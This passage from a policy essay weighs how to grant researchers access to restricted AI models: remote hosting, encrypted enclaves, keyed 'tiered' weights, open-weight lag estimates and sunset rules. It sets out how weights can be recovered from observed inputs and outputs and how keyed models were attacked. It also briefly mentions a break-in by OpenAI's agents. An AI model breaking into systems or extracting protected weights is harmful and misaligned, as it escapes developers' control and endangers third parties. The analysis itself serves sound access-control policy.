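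A little algebra shows why. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get an output *y* = *Wx*. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and a user can see *x* and *y* for 4,096 independent inputs. Placing the inputs side by side in a matrix *X* and the outputs in a matrix *Y* gives *Y* = *WX*, so

*W* = *YX*⁻¹.

The user has recovered that table without opening the file. But *Y* contains as many numbers as *W*, so limiting the volume of readings also limits how much the user can steal.

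Such a limit would hinder honest research too. RAND's suggested cap, 1% of the size of the weights per year, would allow 3.5 gigabytes (GB) for OPT-175B. For each word or word fragment it processes, this model produces 12,288 numbers at each layer, or about 25 kilobytes. All its users together could therefore export the numbers from one layer for only about 142,000 words or fragments a year, about the length of a long novel. Researchers who study a model's internals often need far more, so it makes sense for them to process this data where the weights are.

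### Running code beside the weights

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working service of this kind. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts large open-weight models, and researchers send it experiments using software called NNsight. One example changes three neurons, small units inside a model, in a version of Llama 3.1 so that it completes "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers could run an experiment like this on the remote service.

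1. The researcher writes a few lines of code on their own computer, naming the neurons and the values to give them.
2. NNsight doesn't run the code straight away. It records the steps as a graph, a list of operations and the connections between them.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded.
4. NDIF inserts the researcher's steps into the model's own calculation at the right points and runs both together.
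5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

Several researchers can share one loaded copy of a model. The method also lets them collect gradients, change weights and run training loops, so it covers far more of CSET's categories than a commercial interface does. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service built on this design.

Researchers might choose such a platform even when they could download the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of language models. Among those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although much better open-weight models existed. They suggest this is partly because large models are expensive and difficult to run. A model with 530 billion weights needs about 1,000 GB of GPU memory.

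However, NDIF shares the cost of models that anyone can download, so it doesn't need to keep their weights secret. On a platform for restricted models, a researcher could presumably mark the weights for saving. The host would have to block that, limit how much data each user exports, and check saved results, as secure platforms for health and tax data do. Most results are scores or charts, which staff can check by hand.

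A host can also use confidential computing to protect the weights from intruders and from the company that owns the machines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains the method. Some processors have encryption keys built into the hardware and use them to encrypt data before it leaves the chip. The model runs in an isolated area called a hardware enclave, and a remote user can verify that the enclave is genuine and runs the expected code. A developer could therefore send encrypted weights to a university's computers and release the decryption key only after this check.

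*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites work by Microsoft and Anthropic as a sign that running language models in encrypted enclaves is becoming practical. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that these enclaves aren't designed to withstand someone with physical access to the machine, so users must still trust the data centre. Encryption also doesn't protect against an approved researcher whose own code runs inside the enclave, which is probably why *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists restricted input and output channels alongside encryption.

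### Lighter checks for hosted users

Since hosted users never receive the model file, a host may not need to vet them as strictly. In NTI's framework, Carter and Butchello let hosted access follow the user requirements of the next lower risk level.

| Risk level | To download the full model | To use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Identifiable, legitimate user | Anyone |
| 3 | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate user |
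| 4 | The same, with a specific project | Identifiable, legitimate user with a reason for access |

Carter and Butchello favor hosting because the host keeps control of the model, can monitor its use, and can make sure nobody removes the safeguards. Even simple monitoring helps, such as asking heavy users for more evidence of who they are. If someone asked a general-purpose tool for designs related to a dangerous pathogen, the host could flag the request, then contact the user or withhold the answer. Carter and Butchello also think hosting widens access, because people without programming skills or powerful computers can use a hosted tool.

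They make "appropriate oversight" a condition of hosted access and accept that many of the monitoring methods are underdeveloped. The condition matters a great deal for biological tools because hosting protects the weights, but a harmful protein design is a short piece of text that a host can't take back if it notices it a day later. A host that doesn't screen requests before answering has little reason to relax its checks at level 4.

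### One public file and a secret key

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, instead describe a Tiered Language Model, which anyone can download but only people with a key can use in full. Without the key, it runs as an ordinary, limited model. The key lists which components to swap between layers, which rearranges about 5% of the weights without changing their values. The rearranged model has the extra abilities.

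Earlier researchers had trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, but people could unlock those models by fine-tuning them on a few examples. Putting a secret key into the arrangement of the weights is meant to prevent this. Developers have to allow for the key from the start of training, because rearranging the weights of an ordinary finished model destroys what it has learnt.

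1. The developer generates a random key, which fixes the 5% of weights that it will move.
2. The developer trains the model on public text in both arrangements. The 5% learns only from the keyed arrangement, while the other 95% learns from both. The public model therefore comes to rely mainly on the 95%.
3. The developer freezes the 95% and trains the 5% on restricted material, using the keyed arrangement. This step minimises

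error on the restricted material + *β* × change in the public model's behaviour,

where *β* sets how strongly the developer penalises changes to the public model.

El Feghali and colleagues tried this on two models, with 180 million and 650 million weights. They used harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

- **A language.** They trained the larger model on Spanish text. With the key, its Spanish improved steadily. Without the key, it didn't improve.
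- **Following instructions.** With the key, the larger model's win rate on a standard test rose from about 50% to over 85%, with another AI model as the judge. Without the key, it fell to about 15%.
- **Facts.** The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

Another version had three keys, each of which unlocked one more language. In tests on the smaller model, training the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step added about 5% to the computation, and the public model needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary one.

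The three attacks they tested all targeted the biographies. In the first, the attacker had half of them and fine-tuned the public model on that half, but recovered none of the others. In the second, the attacker knew part of the key, which was almost useless unless it was more than 90% of the key. In the third, the attacker looked for statistical traces in the published weights and partly identified which weights the key moves, but not where they go.

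These results are encouraging but narrow. The fine-tuning test shows only that hidden facts did not resurface, since one invented biography gives no clue to another. Skills may be harder to protect, because an attacker with suitable data can teach them to the public model without the key. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security, and they did not try some attacks, including more systematic searches for the key. Their models are also far smaller than leading language models.

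A leaked key would be worse than an ordinary leak. Everyone who already had the public file could unlock it at once on their own computer, and the developer could not cancel the key. The researchers estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kilobytes. The weights themselves would take up about 200 GB at two bytes each, so monitoring for large transfers would miss the key. The leak would also be hard to trace, because everyone approved for a tier has the same key. In the three-key version, each key moves its own 5% of the weights, so giving 20 holders separate keys would use up the whole model.

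If the developer kept the key and ran the unlocked model only on its own computers, it would be safer to release a weaker model and host the stronger one separately, because the public file would not contain the restricted ability. Tiered Language Models therefore make most sense for abilities that are valuable but not catastrophic, such as knowledge from licensed data, when customers need to run the model themselves.

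### What researchers lose without the file

A provider that runs a model can refuse researchers or change what they are allowed to do. OpenAI changed its fine-tuning interface twice during Miller and colleagues' study, most recently cutting the data limit from 1 GB to 512 MB. This power is most worrying when the research might embarrass the provider. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposed that developers publish rules in advance for granting and withdrawing each type of access. Such rules would make an arbitrary refusal easier to recognise, though researchers would still need someone outside the company to hear an appeal.

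The monitoring that justifies lighter checks also lets the provider see researchers' unpublished ideas. Confidential computing can hide prompts from whoever runs the machines, but it would also hide misuse unless the screening software ran inside the enclave.

Once a provider retires a version of a model, nobody can exactly repeat the experiments that used it. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models, but as little as two weeks for previews. It set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and 11 December for the original GPT-5, 16 months after its release. In CSET's sample, 64 papers used GPT-4 models. A host of restricted weights could reduce this problem by promising to keep each version available for, say, five years after the last paper that used it.

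Hosting also moves the computing bill from the researcher to the host. Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected hosting platforms to be expensive to set up and maintain, and the framework recommends that funders provide free or cheap computing for developers who manage access properly. Sharing one loaded copy, as NDIF does, saves a lot of money on studies that leave the weights unchanged. It saves less on fine-tuning, the most common use in CSET's sample, because each project may produce a different model that needs its own memory. Researchers can avoid storing a full model for each project by training a small add-on instead. For a model with 100 billion weights, an add-on 1% of its size takes up about 2 GB.

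Like a shared university enclave, a platform with many users is a more attractive target, so it isn't always safer than sending out copies. Suppose a host has a 1% chance a year of losing the weights. Sending copies to 100 holders, each with a 0.1% chance of a leak, raises the total risk to 10.4%. Letting the same 100 people work on the host's platform would be much safer, even if that tripled the host's risk to 3%. With only five holders, sending copies would bring the total to 1.5%, so the platform would be riskier at 3%.

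## Moving models between tiers as public models catch up

Restricting a model achieves little once anyone can download an equally dangerous one, whether researchers hold a copy of the restricted model or only use it on a host's computers. A hub with access tiers therefore needs rules for moving models to looser tiers. It also needs a plan for models that it put in too loose a tier.

### Delays, stages and sunsets

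Four terms describe how access can change over time.

- **Delayed release** means that the developer announces a model but holds back the weights for a while before publishing them.
- **Staged release** means publishing in steps, for example smaller versions of a model before larger ones, or access for a small group before everyone else.
- A **sunset rule**, fixed in advance, ends a restriction on a given date or once a condition holds, such as the arrival of an equally capable public model.
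- **Re-tiering** means moving a model to a looser or stricter tier after release. A sunset rule can trigger it, and so can a new test result.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019. The February version had 124 million weights, the May version 355 million, the August version 774 million and the full model, released in November, 1.5 billion. Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions with a few research groups. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two made it more willing to release the full model, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

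The delay had probably stopped mattering by then. In August two researchers from Brown University had published their own model of the same size and design, so for about the last ten weeks OpenAI was withholding a model when people could already download a similar one.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Customers could already pay to use the hosted model.

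Developers also delay releases for commercial reasons. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that the reasons are shifting from safety reviews to business decisions. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1.

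### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

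That test favors open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its own measurement in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran both models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore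 put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range understates V4-Pro's lag, because V4-Pro did worse in the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leader in hacking even when it came out.

Several people have published other estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the months between each open-weight model and the first closed model to reach its score on a widely used index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test in which models judged photographs of half-built furniture. The newest figure for hacking is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the newest overall figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

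| Published in 2026 | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| June | yaroslavvb | General | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| July | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Understanding furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |
| December | Raschka | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

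Most estimates put the lag in general ability at three to six months, and the estimates for particular skills are somewhat longer. The lag has shrunk since 2024, when Epoch's estimates ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary*. It may soon grow again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that tighter US rules on renting chips and closed developers' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers could push Chinese models up to nine months behind.

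### Why the lag is only a proxy

To decide how long a restriction will be useful, a hub needs to estimate how long the restricted model will stay ahead of every public one. The published lags measure something slightly different, for several reasons.

Measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones describe only past models. When AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from February, it learnt how long those models had stayed ahead, but not how long newer ones would. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April. If closed models have just improved that much, open-weight models could take much longer to catch up next time.

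The restricted model may also not be a leading one. If it comes out *b* months behind the best closed model, and public models lag the best closed models by *L* months, its expected lead over public models is only *L* − *b* months. With a lag of four months, a university model that starts two months behind the best would stay ahead for about two months. If *b* is greater than *L*, an equal public model already exists, and there was little reason to restrict the new one.

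Public benchmarks can make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on raising public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference could come from hosting companies, some of which serve degraded versions of open-weight models, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

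Public models may also lag by a different amount on the specific ability that led to the restriction. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, and none of the estimates above covers biological design tools. For those tools, the lag may depend on how soon someone else collects similar laboratory data, which could take years or never happen.

### How long a restriction lasts

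A restriction stops protecting people when an equal public model arrives or when a holder leaks the weights, whichever comes first. Suppose the equal model arrives after exactly *L* years, and each of *n* holders has a chance *p* of leaking the file in a year. According to the leak formula given earlier, the chance that nobody has leaked it by time *t* is e^(−*npt*). Adding up that chance over the whole period from 0 to *L* gives the expected protected time:

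∫₀ᴸ e^(−*npt*) d*t* = (1 − e^(−*npL*)) / (*np*).

The table uses the illustrative leak rate of 0.1% a year. The eight-month column covers the case where benchmarks understate the lag by half, and the two-year column might suit a specialised tool that few other groups are trying to build.

| Holders | Equal model after 4 months | After 8 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 months | 7.7 months | 21.8 months |
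| 1,000 | 3.4 months | 5.8 months | 10.4 months |
| 10,000 | 1.2 months | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

With 10,000 holders, the lag hardly matters because the first leak comes after about 1.2 months on average. With 1,000 holders, the restriction lasts on average for 85% of a four-month lag, but only 43% of a two-year lag. A hub can therefore approve more people when competitors are close behind, but should be much more selective with a model that nobody else is likely to match soon.

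The results depend heavily on *p*, which is very uncertain. If *p* were 5%, the guess based on LLaMA's leak, then even 100 holders would reduce the expected protected time under a four-month restriction to 1.9 months. Uncertainty about when public models catch up matters less. If equally capable public models arrive at a random time, after an average wait of *L*, the expected protected time is *L*/(1 + *npL*), which gives 3.0 months for 1,000 holders and 0.9 for 10,000.

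In the break-even formula given earlier, a restriction prevents *hk* units of harm a month until the model leaks publicly, but it blocks *r* units of research a month for as long as it stays in place. Suppose *hk* is 10, *r* is 3, the lag is four months and there are 10,000 holders. If the hub keeps the restriction for all four months, it prevents about 11.6 units of harm and blocks 12 of research, a net loss even before counting the cost of testing and review. If it lifts the restriction as soon as the leak becomes public, the net benefit is about 8 units.

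This is a good argument for ending a restriction after a confirmed public leak as well as when an equally capable public model appears. But an automatic rule would give people who want the model to be open a reason to leak it. A hub could instead promise to review the tier within a week of a leak, and keep the restriction if the leaked copy seems to have reached only a few people.

### Correcting a tier that was wrong

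A hub can loosen a tier at any time, but tightening one doesn't affect the copies people already have. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of 3 million downloads a month, a hub that tightened access a day after release would already have served the file about 100,000 times.

Tightening access can do some good within the vetted tier, because the hub knows who has copies and has a contract with each holder. It could require most holders to delete their copies and let a few continue. But when UK Biobank tried to end access to downloaded data, 700 institutions had not confirmed deletion, and a hub should expect similar gaps.

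The GLM models show how a tier can become wrong even when no one made a mistake in testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai had set out to make the model better at finding flaws, but did not intend such a large gain in exploiting them. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

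GLM-5.2 was already public under a permissive licence when this happened. A hub that had given it a loose tier in June, based on careful tests, would have learnt in August that the same weights could become more than twice as good at this kind of attack, and could have done little about it. Few people could repeat what Z.ai did, since the company trained the model on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces than its staff could build by hand. A well-funded group might, though, and better training methods will make it easier.

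Because a loose tier is so hard to correct, even a short delay for extra tests can be worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that tests during a delay of *d* months reveal a danger that the hub would otherwise discover too late. If they do, the hub keeps the model restricted for the whole lag, which is worth (*hk* − *r*)*L*. If they don't, the delay has cost *rd* in research. Ignoring the cost of testing, the delay pays off when

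*q*(*hk* − *r*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*rd*.

Suppose a dangerous model would do 20 times as much preventable harm as the research is worth, and the lag is four months. A two-week delay is then worthwhile if the tests have at least a 0.7% chance of finding that the model is dangerous. If the harm were only 1.5 times the value of the research, the chance would have to be at least 20%. Routine delays therefore make sense for models close to a danger threshold, but not for ordinary ones.

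Evaluators can do useful work in that time. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the latest closed models. K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 targets, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. Eleven days were enough for a preliminary assessment of hacking ability, though probably not for a study of what fine-tuning could add.

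### Whether an equal public model should end a restriction

The usual argument for a sunset rule is about marginal risk, the extra harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If an equally capable model is already public, an attacker can use that one, so restricting the other adds little protection. OpenAI, for example, expected the release of gpt-oss to add only a small amount of new risk because another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on biology tests.

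A rule agreed in advance also protects researchers from needless delays. Hosts might be blamed for opening a model too early but rarely for opening it too late, so without a rule many restrictions would probably remain after they were no longer needed.

Critics of marginal risk reply that each release can justify the next. A developer publishes a model slightly better than the best public one and argues that the difference is small. That model becomes the new baseline, and the next developer makes the same argument. GPT-2's credibility scores are a small example. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the August version, but the August version had scored 0.65 higher than the May version, for a total increase of 0.84.

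This objection applies only if the hub releases restricted models that still exceed the best public one in dangerous ability. Let *B* be the dangerous ability of the best public model, and suppose the hub releases a restricted model whenever its ability is at most *B* + *δ*, where *δ* is the gap the hub will ignore. After *m* releases, the best public model's ability could reach *B* + *mδ*, which grows without limit as *m* increases. If *δ* is zero, the hub's releases never raise *B*, so the hub can avoid the ratchet by requiring a full match. Epoch's generous test would not work as a trigger for release, because it can count a public model as having caught up when the restricted one is probably still better.

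Even a strict rule doesn't control what other developers publish. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Under a sunset rule, the least careful developer would in effect set the tier for everyone else's models. Keeping those models locked would not undo that developer's release, so I think the rule is right to loosen access to them. But the hub should not treat the release as evidence that the ability was never dangerous.

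Marginal risk also depends on price, not just skill. On the short tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. If a restricted model matched a public one in skill but cost far less to run, releasing it could let criminals attack many more targets. A sunset rule should therefore compare models at the same cost as well as at their best.

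A fixed end date would be simpler than a comparison and would need no judge, but it can lift a restriction at the wrong time. Suppose Anthropic had given vetted researchers the weights of Mythos 5 in June 2026 under a four-month sunset. The restriction would have ended in October, when GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. It would be better for the date to trigger a review, with the restriction ending unless somebody produces evidence that no public model is equal to the restricted one.

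### Who declares that two models are equal

The GLM-5.3 results also show how much the choice of test matters. Z.ai reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software. A judge relying on CyberGym would have considered the models equal in August and ended any restriction on Mythos 5, while one relying on ExploitBench would have kept it. The hub should therefore name the tests when it imposes a restriction, before anyone knows which tests would favor the outcome they want.

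Developers are poorly placed to judge whether public models have caught up with a restricted one. A developer that wants to release its model openly gains from saying early that they have, while one that sells hosted access gains from never saying so. Anthropic argued in June that other public models could find the flaws that had worried the US government, which may have been true but also served its interests. Warnings from rivals need the same caution. In August Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, said that open-weight models near the state of the art in hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

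Government institutes are the most plausible judges. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI reached a similar conclusion with different tests, and a hub could reasonably require both institutes to agree. But most of this published work covers hacking, so a hub that restricted a biological tool might have to pay for its own comparison. An institute would also have to test the public model after a serious attempt to improve it, as with the capability tests described earlier. AISI did not do this, and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models as a result.

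### What defenders can do with the delay

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards, though those few months help only if defenders use them.

In hacking, defenders can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. Z.ai says that Chinese security teams working with GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. According to baeke.info (2026), the company had disclosed 53 of them on its public list at launch and was still withholding details of the other 2,383. Disclosing the rest in the two weeks before the planned release would have meant about 170 a day. Even over 3.4 months, the protected time for 1,000 holders, it would have meant about 23 a day. Software makers commonly get 90 days to fix a reported flaw, so two weeks gives most of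 them time to start work but not to finish.

A security fix doesn't protect people until they install it. In October, researchers at Epoch used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that the makers of Firefox had published in the browser's source code but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned those fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help an attacker until users get the update, and a delay that ends before then may achieve less than its length suggests.

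People in the field disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit more when such a model becomes public. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models had refused to help. According to The Next Web, its chief executive, Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do.

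Both could be right about different defenders. A large technology company can scan its code with a new model within days, and would gain from early access to the weights. A hospital depends on its suppliers to send updates and on a small staff to install them. A delay protects the hospital only if its suppliers can use the model in the meantime, so a hub that restricts a hacking model should give the makers of widely used software early access.
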